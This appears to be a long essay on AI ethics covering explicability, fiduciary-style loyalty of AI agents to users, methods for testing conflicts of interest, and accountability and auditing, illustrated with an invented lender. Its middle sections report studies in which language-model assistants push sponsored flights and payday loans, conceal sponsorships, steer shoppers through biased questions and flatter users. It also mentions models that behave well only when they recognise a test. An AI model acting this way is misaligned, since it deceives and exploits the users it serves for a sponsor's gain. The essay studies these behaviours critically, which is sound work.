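In an article on radiology, Frank Ursin and colleagues derived the parts of explicability from the older principles. Preventing harm requires doctors to explain their reasoning and encourages developers to build tools that people can oversee. Autonomy requires an honest conversation about how the doctor assessed the patient. Justice requires that patients understand a decision well enough to appeal against it on equal terms.

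Defenders of explicability dispute step 1. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first presented their four principles as a middle level between moral theories and practical rules, which people with different theories could all accept. A principle at that level needs broad agreement but doesn't need a goal of its own. Joseph DeMarco proposed one in 2005, the "mutuality principle", under which doctors should look for a course of action that serves all the basic values when two of them seem to conflict. It is about the original four principles and does not follow from any of them. Explicability could have the same standing if using a tool that nobody understands were wrong under every plausible moral theory. But that claim is too strong, since doctors were right to prescribe aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

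The critics seem right that explicability protects nothing entirely new. Even the hospital's reason for rejecting the pneumonia network, that nobody knew what else it had learned, falls under the duty not to expose patients to needless risk. But explicability guides choices that the other principles leave open. "Do no harm" does not specify that a lender should save the inputs behind each refusal or name a manager responsible for the model. A requirement can therefore deserve its place on a list of principles even if it derives from others, and loyalty should be judged by whether it also guides choices the others leave open.

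### How French loyalty became English fairness

In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to its government, proposed that online platforms owe their users *loyauté* (loyalty). According to CNIL's full French report of 2017, this meant ranking or listing content in good faith, without diverting the service to purposes unrelated to users' interests. Platforms would have to choose criteria that serve their users and disclose those criteria without being asked. *L'Ethique des algorithmes en santé* (Balagué, 2017) notes that the 2016 Digital Republic Act introduced the loyalty of platforms into French legislation.

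CNIL valued this definition for the words "users' interests". An operator could describe its algorithm accurately and still break the rule, because loyalty also limits which criteria the operator may choose. CNIL added that "loyalty of algorithms" is shorthand for the loyalty of the people who design and deploy them.

CNIL then proposed extending loyalty to all algorithms, so that a medical decision aid, for example, would not give too much weight to filling a hospital's beds. It also proposed that users' interests include collective ones, such as exposure to a range of opinions. Because designers may not know what a learning system has learned, CNIL suggested that a loyal algorithm should not produce or reinforce discrimination, even without their knowledge.

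The last extension takes loyalty well beyond conflicts of interest, since a lender can discriminate by accident without putting anyone's interests ahead of the applicant's. This breadth may explain why CNIL's English summaries use both "loyalty" and "fairness". One of them, *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017), uses "fairness" but still states that users' interest "must prevail in any case".

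*L'IA du Quotidien peut-elle être Éthique ?* (Castets-Renard, Besse and colleagues, 2018), an article by three mathematicians and a lawyer, also refers to the *loyauté* of machine learning algorithms in its full title. The English version, *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?* (Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues), uses "fairness" instead. The article calls for decisions that avoid discrimination, that a human can explain and answer for, and that are as accurate as possible. A loan model could meet all three requirements while the lender used it to sell people more expensive loans than they need.

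French researchers also used "loyalty" in a narrower sense. CERNA (2018), a research ethics commission for computing, addresses its recommendations on machine learning to the people who design and build systems. The recommendations, which Balagué summarises, cover data, autonomy, explicability, decisions, consent and responsibility, with no separate heading for loyalty. The adjective *loyale* appears only where CERNA demands that researchers document a system's known limits sincerely, loyally and completely, which is close to asking for honesty.

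### AI loyalty and fiduciary duty

The English-language proposals concentrate on conflicts of interest. In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent, and prioritises users' interests. They are concerned about assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which seem to work for the user but may have conflicts built in. In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) ask "for whom does an AI system work?" They want designers to make some systems primarily benefit their users, or at minimum to disclose the conflicts they cannot avoid. Disclosing conflicts is a form of transparency, so the distinctive demand of loyalty is to give users priority.

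The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on fiduciaries, people such as doctors, lawyers and trustees who must act in another person's interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though you were willing to pay that much. Because of the duty of loyalty, you don't have to forbid every such trick in advance.

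The law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending fiduciary duties to companies that hold people's data, and he calls these companies information fiduciaries. Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, write that under this proposal Facebook, Google and Twitter would owe their users special duties modelled on those of doctors, lawyers and accountants.

Later authors base the duty on what a system invites people to believe. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a company that designs a conversational agent to seem as attentive and competent as an adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. A platform that takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asks about small-business loans. If a conflict of interest were serious enough, the agent might decline to answer and say why. Erickson answers the objection that a hammer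 owes nobody loyalty by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies behind the agent.

Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives the fullest account of when a duty of loyalty arises. The company must have power over the user's interests and have undertaken to act for the user, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Power alone is not enough, since employers have it over employees without being their fiduciaries. According to Lange, a company can give the undertaking through a product's design, even if its terms of service deny it. The undertaking is stronger when a company builds the system for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to confide in it, and intends them to use it for months.

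### A transparent purchase

Riedl and Desai also describe a disloyal shopping agent. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. It buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer, so a transparency requirement would already rule this out.

Now suppose that the company hides nothing. It publishes its rule, which is to choose the offer with the lowest value of

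price − commission paid to the company

The seller at $450 pays a commission of $40 and the other seller pays none, so the values are 450 − 40 = 410 and 425 − 0 = 425. The agent buys at $450 and then sends the user both prices, the commission, the calculation and the name of the manager responsible. The company has been transparent, and its explanation is complete, faithful and easy to check, but the user has still paid $25 more so that the company could earn $40.

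Beneficence does not clearly forbid this purchase, because the money only moves between the user, the company and the sellers, and a principle of doing good to everyone gives no obvious reason to favour one of them. In medicine, beneficence does favour the patient, but only because the doctor's role already directs the duty towards the patient. Loyalty gives the shopping agent's company a similar role towards the user.

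Autonomy comes closer to covering this case. If the agent had shown both offers before paying and the user had knowingly picked the one at $450, nobody would have been wronged. Fiduciary law likewise permits self-dealing when the beneficiary consents. But people use agents so that they don't have to approve every purchase, and a published rule they never read is poor evidence of consent. Surveys cited in Khan and Pozen's summary of their essay suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know the company collects data to classify their interests.

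The company could also avoid the duty by describing the agent as a sales tool for certain sellers, since users would then have no more reason to expect loyalty than they have in a car showroom. But if it offers to shop on someone's behalf, a disclaimer in a footnote does not remove the duty.

The other principles also don't easily explain what is wrong with a conflict of interest that does no damage. Suppose that next week the seller who pays the commission is also the cheapest. The user loses nothing, but Lange would still find a breach. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that influence. Under a purely outcome-based principle, the company would be at fault only after a bad purchase, while loyalty requires it to remove commissions from the rule beforehand.

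Legal theorists disagree about whether a duty of loyalty is basic. Easterbrook and Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are only the contract terms people would have agreed on if they had bargained. On that view, loyalty follows from respect for agreements. It would still be worth listing, as explicability is, because it settles whose interests come first. Loyalty has a better claim than explicability to protect something new, the ability to rely on someone else's judgement. But that claim holds only where a company has offered to act for the user, so loyalty is a separate requirement for some systems but not all.

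### Duties to shareholders

The best-known criticism is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little economic reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen doubt that anyone could resolve the conflict in users' favour without dismantling the company's advertising business.

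Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this misreads the corporate law of Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated. Directors there must pursue profit within the law. If the law obliged a company to be loyal to its users, directors who deliberately broke that obligation could themselves be liable to shareholders, however profitable the breach. Financial firms have long had duties to both clients and shareholders, and Tuch finds no court or regulator that saw a contradiction between them.

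This answers the legal objection only for duties that the law imposes. A voluntary principle of loyalty does not legally bind directors, so shareholders' interests may well prevail. Tuch calls it an open question whether loyalty would leave the advertising business intact, and adds that having to change a business is not a decisive argument against a duty.

Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with doctors, because Facebook supplies access to a network rather than expert judgement about one person's problem, and it does not need its users' intimate data to do so. This is a good reason not to treat every platform as a fiduciary. It applies much less to an assistant that gives individual financial advice, because the assistant needs to know about the person's debts and offers a judgement.

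They also worry that calling dominant companies fiduciaries may encourage complacency about their power and delay stronger measures, such as action against their business model. Lange therefore presents fiduciary duties as a complement to regulation and competition policy, and limits them to assistants that people use over long periods, though legislators might not keep to those limits.

### When the user is not the person affected

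Loyalty to users would not help the applicant whom the hypothetical lender refused. The user of the loan model is the loan officer, who works for the lender, so a perfectly loyal model would serve the lender. Requiring the model to be loyal to the applicant instead would make little sense, because the lender and the applicant are on opposite sides of a contract and the lender has to refuse some people. Fairness, the duty to explain and the law are what protect the applicant.

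The lender's chat assistant is different, because the applicant uses it directly. If the lender advertises it as "your personal credit adviser", the assistant should mention that a rival's loan or no loan at all might suit the applicant better. If the lender doesn't want that, it should present the assistant as one that answers questions truthfully but works for the lender.

CNIL's hospital example falls between these cases. The doctor uses the decision aid but is already bound to act for the patient. A tool that serves the doctor's proper purpose must therefore serve the patient too, so the number of empty beds should not influence a diagnosis.

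Loyalty to one person can also harm others. An assistant that filled in the loan application could help its user most by overstating their income. Human agents may not do this, since an agent's authority never extends to breaking the law. Riedl and Desai add that third parties need to know whom an agent represents, so that they can decide whether to deal with that person. Some harms are lawful and collective, as when a navigation service sends thousands of drivers down the same quiet street to save each of them two minutes. CNIL would make such collective interests part of loyalty. It seems clearer to treat them as limits on loyalty, because a duty to serve both the user and everyone else would leave unclear whose interests come first.

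### Wishes and interests

People do not always want what is good for them, so a company loyal to its users has to decide whether to serve their wishes or their interests. Serving only their wishes leads to flattery. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings, and because raters reward agreement, the assistants learn to affirm what users already think.

Lange distinguishes the measures a company might train on by whether they create a conflict of interest. Feedback that tracks whether people benefited creates none. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for that feedback, so relying on them is at first a lack of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery and doesn't fix this because doing so would reduce use of the product. Targets for retention or revenue create a conflict because they tie the company's choices to its own gain. Lange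 holds that a company must eliminate such a conflict if it can, otherwise prevent it from affecting users, and stop the activity if it can do neither.

An agent that serves only a user's interests becomes paternalistic. Erickson considers a user who asks for the best vape. An agent concerned only with health would refuse, but Erickson thinks an agent should give the information, warn of the risk and leave the choice to the user. It should refuse only in egregious cases, depending on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects other people. These factors do not produce a precise rule, so reasonable designers could disagree about when to refuse.

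The disagreement matters less than it may appear. In the $450 purchase, the user's wishes and interests both favoured the cheaper offer, and only the company's interest favoured the other. A duty of loyalty needs no theory of what makes a life go well to forbid putting the company's interest first. Where the user's wishes and interests conflict, the company should at least not profit from how it resolves the conflict. A lender's assistant that encourages an applicant to borrow more "because you deserve it" flatters the applicant for the lender's benefit.

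### A limited duty

A defensible duty would apply when a company offers a system as acting for its user and the user has to rely on the system's judgement. The company would then have to:

1. keep its own gain, and that of its sponsors, from changing the system's advice or actions to the user's disadvantage;
2. remove conflicts of interest where it can, and disclose the rest before the user relies on the system, with a real chance to choose otherwise;
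3. pursue the user's stated goals, and warn of serious risks without overriding the user's lawful choices;
4. stay within the law and refrain from deceiving others on the user's behalf.

The company could still charge for its service. A monthly fee that does not depend on which item the agent buys gives the company no reason to prefer the more expensive one.

| System | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|
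| Shopping agent or loan-comparison assistant that acts for a consumer | Yes, and commissions must not affect its choices |
| General assistant that someone uses and confides in for months | Yes, and more strictly the more it invites people to rely on it |
| Lender's chat assistant | Only if the lender presents it as the applicant's adviser |
| Lender's scoring model | Not towards the applicant, to whom the lender owes fairness and reasons |
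| Doctor's diagnostic aid | Yes, through the doctor's duty to the patient |
| Film recommender | In the weaker French sense of ranking in good faith and publishing the criteria |

Several companies may have control over a system. If a shop builds its agent on another firm's language model, the shop decides whether the agent takes commissions into account, while the model's provider decides whether training rewards flattery. Lange would hold each responsible for what it controls. That rule doesn't settle the case where someone downloads a model and runs it at home, since the developer can no longer change how it behaves, and Lange leaves open whether anyone owes that user loyalty. Lange also leaves for later what a company should do when two users want the last seat on the same flight. The company could at least allocate the seat by a published rule rather than by which user is worth more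 to it.

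## Testing a system for conflicts of interest

An ordinary experiment can measure whether a system is loyal to its user. The tester gives the system a reason to favour someone else, keeps everything else the same, and counts how often its answers change.

Suppose the invented lender turns its chat assistant into an adviser that compares loans from several banks. The tester shows it two €8,000 loans that differ only in the interest rate, 6% and 9%. In 200 runs, the tester adds to the assistant's instructions that the bank offering the 9% loan pays the lender a commission. In another 200, the tester leaves this out. If the assistant recommends the 9% loan in 20 runs without the commission and 90 runs with it, the commission raised the share of runs recommending that loan from 10% to 45%, a difference of 35 percentage points, give or take 8. The tester should also swap the banks' names between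 runs, so that a preference for a familiar bank isn't mistaken for an effect of the commission.

A disloyal assistant could also recommend the right loan and still serve the sponsor in other ways. The tester should therefore count how often it:

- brings up the sponsor's product after the user has chosen another;
- describes that product more favourably than the facts justify;
- leaves out the price or the sponsorship;
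- promotes a product that is likely to harm the user.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured all of these behaviours, starting with the recommendations of 23 models. Each model acted as the assistant of a flight booking site sponsored by a few randomly chosen airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The user's job and circumstances suggested that they were either well off or poor. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, apparent wealth and reasoning setting (with or without written reasoning).

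The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of all its trials. When users seemed poor, eight models recommended it more than half the time, and only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) did so in under 30% of trials. A wealthy user can more easily afford the extra cost, but gains nothing from paying twice as much for a similar flight.

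Written reasoning widened the gap between wealthier and poorer users, raising the rate for wealthier users by 17.5 percentage points on average. The rate for poorer users fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

To separate concern for the user's money from concern for the company's income, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth w and the commission rate r. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

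log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c₁ − c₂) / w + γ × r × c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight and c₂ the price of the sponsored one. The parameter α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. With prices of $600 and $1,300, the fraction is −0.14 for a user with $5,000 and −0.0035 for one with $200,000. A positive β therefore makes the model less likely to recommend the sponsored flight mainly when the extra cost is a large share of the user's wealth.

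Most models had a high α and a positive β, but γ was less consistent. The existence of a sponsor was usually enough to sway their advice, and a larger commission rarely swayed it further. Halving commissions would therefore give a company little reason to expect better advice.

Some models recommended flights the user could not afford. When the user had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. The average was 31.5% when the user could afford neither flight.

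Instructing the models to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsor less. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. A deployer who adds such an instruction needs to repeat the test to see the instruction's effect.

### Pushing, concealing and harming

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. The table shows results for six models when they reasoned in writing, with figures for poorer users before those for wealthier ones. The last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

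| Model | Mentions the sponsored flight | Describes it more favourably | Conceals the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 55% / 31% | 55% / 77% | 61% / 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% / 31% | 11% / 16% | 83% / 96% |

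For Claude's mentions, Wu and colleagues give lower figures in their text (28% and 50%) than in their table. They detected no false statements about either flight. Because they shuffled the sponsors, an impartial model should have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Across all models, replies concealed the sponsorship in 65% of cases and the price in 21%. A tester needs several measures. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, never hid the price or praised the sponsored flight above the other, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

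The last experiments covered services the user did not need or that could do harm. Every model solved a maths problem when asked, but some also advertised a sponsored study service. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while the GPT models never did. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice, nine of ten models recommended the sponsor, a payday lender offering short-term loans at very high cost, in at least 60% of replies. Their instructions were to promote the lender only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in 0% to 1% of replies, so a model can receive a sponsor's instruction and still refuse to promote a harmful product.

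### How the measurement can go wrong

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models with public weights and two from OpenAI. They used a second language model, the judge, to classify most of the replies. Their first attempt contained three faults that produced no error message:

1. They allowed the judge only 64 tokens. A judge that reasoned before answering used them all up and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results suggested about 65%.
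2. Some models put their answer to the user in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, which lowered the measured rate of unrequested mentions.
3. The judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their answers. It saw the sponsors there and concluded that the model had told the user about them. Measured concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original paper.

The first result made the models look far more loyal than they were. A tester can catch such faults by reading a few dozen raw replies next to the judge's labels.

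After the corrections, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in an average of 46.9% of trials, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to users who seemed wealthy. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, increasing the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate by 78 to 80 percentage points, while increasing the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference.

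Each model's rate comes from 100 trials, so the margin of error for a rate of 47% is 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. Two models that score 45% and 50% may therefore be equally loyal. The average over all 1,000 trials has a margin of 3 points, but it describes these ten models and does not predict the rate of an eleventh. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that favours the sponsor 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 trials.

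The results varied more with the choice of judge than by chance. On the same 1,000 replies, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Their results differed most on concealment of the sponsorship, which one judge found in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. The concealment figures in the table above are therefore less certain than the figures for mentions.

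### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tested short requests that a user could add to the question. One asked for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable flight. This request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models.

The table may account for little of the reduction, since another request, which only told the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not to discuss sponsorship, cut the rate on the open models to 2.4%. Both requests replace the model's judgement with the user's rule, which works for flights on similar schedules but not for choosing a pension or a doctor. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser, which is closer to asking for loyalty, only reduced the rate to 20.1%.

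A person in financial distress is unlikely to think of such requests. The open models promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against these loans would also have counted. They estimated from 30 replies that fewer than 2% were counted by mistake. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if 5% were mistakes, there would be about a one in five chance of finding none in 30 replies. Correcting for a 5% error rate would still leave the open models' rate at about 91%.

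### Influence that never reaches the recommendation

An assistant can steer people by choosing which questions to ask, even if a neutral system makes the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers. Suppose headphones A cost $103 and the sponsor's headphones, B, cost $114. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is much better on another feature, and the batteries are equally good. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the other feature truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender picks B. By the shopper's own preferences, A would score 0.76 and B 0.52.

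In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsor's product 40% of the time after neutral questions. The rate did not change when the model asking the questions was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but was instructed to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the model was instructed to ask about the sponsor's strength but not the rival's. The simulation therefore shows that biased questions can steer the recommendation, but not that assistants ask them without being instructed to. A judge examined 20 of the biased conversations and rated every final recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers. Because the final answer can look faultless, a tester has to compare the questions asked with and without a sponsor.

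A paid result can also reach an assistant through the tools it uses. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined tools that assistants call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to outside services. Only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers showed evidence of advertising. But of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. An assistant with no sponsor of its own could pass these ads on as ordinary results, so a loyalty test should include tools that return both labelled and unlabelled paid items.

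Users cannot be relied on to notice a conflict of interest. In an experiment for *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people struggled to detect personalised advertisements that a chatbot wove into its answers. The advertisements lowered the model's scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so ordinary quality tests would probably miss them too. Li also describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot led people to choose sponsored e-books much more often than search-style placement did. When people could then swap their book for a dollar, the groups did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the persuaded people valued their books less.

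Flattery creates a conflict of interest even when no sponsor is involved, because a company can gain from answers that keep people coming back. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet participants rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A tester can check for flattery by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and counting how often the assistant agrees with the narrator.

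### Advertising policies and what auditors observe

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, on its free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements do not influence answers, are always labelled, and appear separately from them. During the test, they were not to appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of advertisements. That promise applies to Anthropic's own product, whereas the sponsors in Wu and colleagues' experiments belonged to a booking site, which could build its assistant on any company's model. In January 2026, Google had no plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026).

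In an independent audit, Emma Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 advertisements through 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found them clearly separate from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts that simulated people in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements, though the researchers could not determine why. The odds fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so they were about a third lower when income was $20,000 higher (0.98²⁰ = 0.67).

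The rule about health is harder to reconcile with observation. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search marketing firm SE Ranking, found advertisements on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. This does not prove a breach, because the prompts were commercial and OpenAI may not class all of them as sensitive, but it is a reason for OpenAI to publish which topics it excludes from advertising.

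These methods have not shown that the answers are independent. SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source, but an answer can favour a company without citing it. To test independence, an auditor has to compare answers produced under conditions that differ only in whether there is an advertiser to favour.

### A prompted sponsor is not an advertising system

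In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model that wrote the answer also read the instruction about sponsors. By contrast, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a dedicated language model to interpret the conversation and run auctions for advertising space. The 83% rate for Grok 4.1 Fast therefore indicates what could happen if a booking site gave it such instructions. It is not an estimate of how often any deployed chatbot slants its advice.

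The experiments could also miss bias in a deployed system. A company might train its model on sales figures or remove rival products before they reach the model, and no instruction would reveal either. Wu and colleagues also measured the user's interest mainly by price, although a traveller may care more about arriving on time.

Testing the deployed product is harder because its answers vary. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked several chatbots 117 real shopping questions three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only about 18% of all the products it named appeared in both answers, though inconsistent product names make this an underestimate. Testing through the API is no substitute, because it shared only 12% of its source websites with the consumer version of ChatGPT when both were sent identical questions moments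 apart.

OpenAI lets free users turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and count how often the answers recommend an advertiser. If the rate without advertisements is 20%, an auditor would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would have to check that both groups get the same model, and repeat the test when the advertisement format changes. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was already testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

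This comparison would miss a bias towards advertisers that affects every account. The auditor could look for such a bias by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts advertising, and comparing the change with that of similar companies that never advertise.

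## Assigning responsibility and checking it by audit

Accountability, the second half of explicability, means that someone has to answer for a system's faults. Finding a fault achieves little without it, and it is hard to establish when several organisations contribute to one decision.

### Four organisations behind one refusal

Suppose the invented lender buys most of its system from others. A credit register supplies the applicant's debts, and a score vendor converts them into a "financial stability score", which replaces debt in the formula. A software firm trained the formula and sells it to the lender. The register lists a debt of €12,000, and the vendor's score lowers z by 1.2. As before, z is −0.6 and the lender refuses the loan.

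| Organisation | What it knows | What it can change | What it must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (credit register) | Who reported each debt, and when | Wrong or outdated entries | The source and date of each entry, and any corrections |
| Score vendor | How it converts debts into a score | Its scoring method | The data and method behind this applicant's score |
| Model provider | The past loans it trained on, and its test results | The features and weights | Error rates by group, known limits, and what changed in each version |
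| Lender | Who is applying, for what, and what the loan officer did | The threshold, the officers' powers, and whether to use the model at all | The whole record of the decision, and why it chose these suppliers |

If the register still lists a car loan that the applicant has paid off, as in the earlier example, the refusal is a mistake. Yet the vendor can truthfully say that it scored the data it received, the software firm that its formula worked as designed, and the lender that the applicant scored too low. The lender should answer to the applicant for the whole decision, since it is the only one of the four that dealt with the applicant and could have decided differently. It can then use its contracts to make each supplier correct its part.

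Suppliers still need duties of their own, because the lender cannot retrain a model it bought. But developers do not always understand the contexts in which others will use their systems, as federal agencies warned in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) recommends that policymakers also consider how developers release a system. A firm that runs the model on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer at once, while one that lets customers download it has to persuade each of them to install the correction.

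### Records that make a decision reconstructible

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot writes that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

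For example, the score vendor might change its method in September, so that a debt of €12,000 lowers z by 1.2 instead of 0.6. In August the same application would have scored zero and got the loan. If the lender logged only "refused", it could not tell that the vendor's update had caused the refusal.

| Record | Entry for the refused applicant | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Formula 3.2; vendor's September scoring method | Whether an update changed the result |
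| Inputs | Income €40,000 (payslips); debt €12,000 (register, 1 December), converted to −1.2; one year in job | Whether a figure was wrong, and who supplied it |
| Threshold | Zero; set by the credit committee in March | Whether the lender had moved the pass mark |
| Human intervention | Officer opened the payslips, spent four minutes on the file and left the result unchanged | Whether anyone examined the case |
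| Reasons for design choices | Memo on why time in the job is an input, with its author and the alternatives rejected | Whether anyone considered people who change jobs to care for a relative |

The lender's purchase contract has to require the vendor to provide its part of this record. The lender should also write the design memo when it makes the choice, since a justification written after a complaint is poor evidence of what the designers considered.

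### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

An applicant may suspect that the lender quietly applied a stricter threshold to people from one neighbourhood. Publishing the rule would not settle this, because the lender might publish one rule and use another. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe how an organisation can prove that it followed a rule fixed in advance in every case, without publishing the rule. They call this property procedural regularity. For the lender, the method could work like this:

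1. Before deciding any cases, the lender publishes c = H(rule, r). H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The secret r is a long random number.
2. The lender publishes a similar code for each applicant's data, and gives the applicant the means to check that code.
3. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule behind c, applied to the data behind the applicant's code, produces that result.
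4. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the rule and r, anyone with access to them can recompute c and confirm that the lender has not substituted a different rule.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if each of the formula's four numbers had 1,000 plausible values, a computer that tried a billion formulas a second could test all 10¹² in about 17 minutes.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* presents a protocol of this kind, which produces logs that the public can check. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret surveillance orders and finds them efficient enough for the whole US federal judiciary. Proofs about a large neural network take far more computation than proofs about a short formula, but they are less necessary for a short formula because it is hard to keep secret.

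Procedural regularity guarantees only that a rule is applied consistently. A lender could commit to a rule that penalises a neighbourhood and then prove that it had penalised everyone there equally. The proof would also be valid for the applicant with the paid-off car loan, because the lender did apply its rule to the figure it had. Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination, but someone must still examine the rule or its results.

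### What auditors can detect with different access

| Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Different refusal rates between groups; results that change when one input changes | Rare faults, the cause of a difference, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Documents | Unsuitable training data, tests that nobody ran, changes that nobody approved | Whatever the documents omit or misstate |
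| The model itself | Every rule in a readable model; the response of an opaque one to any case the auditor tries | Wrong input data, how officers use the score, and much of what a large network has learned |

Suppose a programming error causes a model to refuse every applicant whose income is recorded in a foreign currency, and that these are one applicant in 1,000. An auditor who submits 500 random applications has a 61% chance of missing the error (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and would need to submit about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Someone who can read the code might find the error in an afternoon, but finding out whether officers overrule the model more often for applicants they like requires the decision records.

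The kinds of access therefore work best together. An auditor can check a figure in the model card, such as a 20% error rate for self-employed people, by recomputing it from the lender's records. The auditor should choose the records, because a lender that selects its own test data can pick cases where the model does well.

### New York City's hiring law

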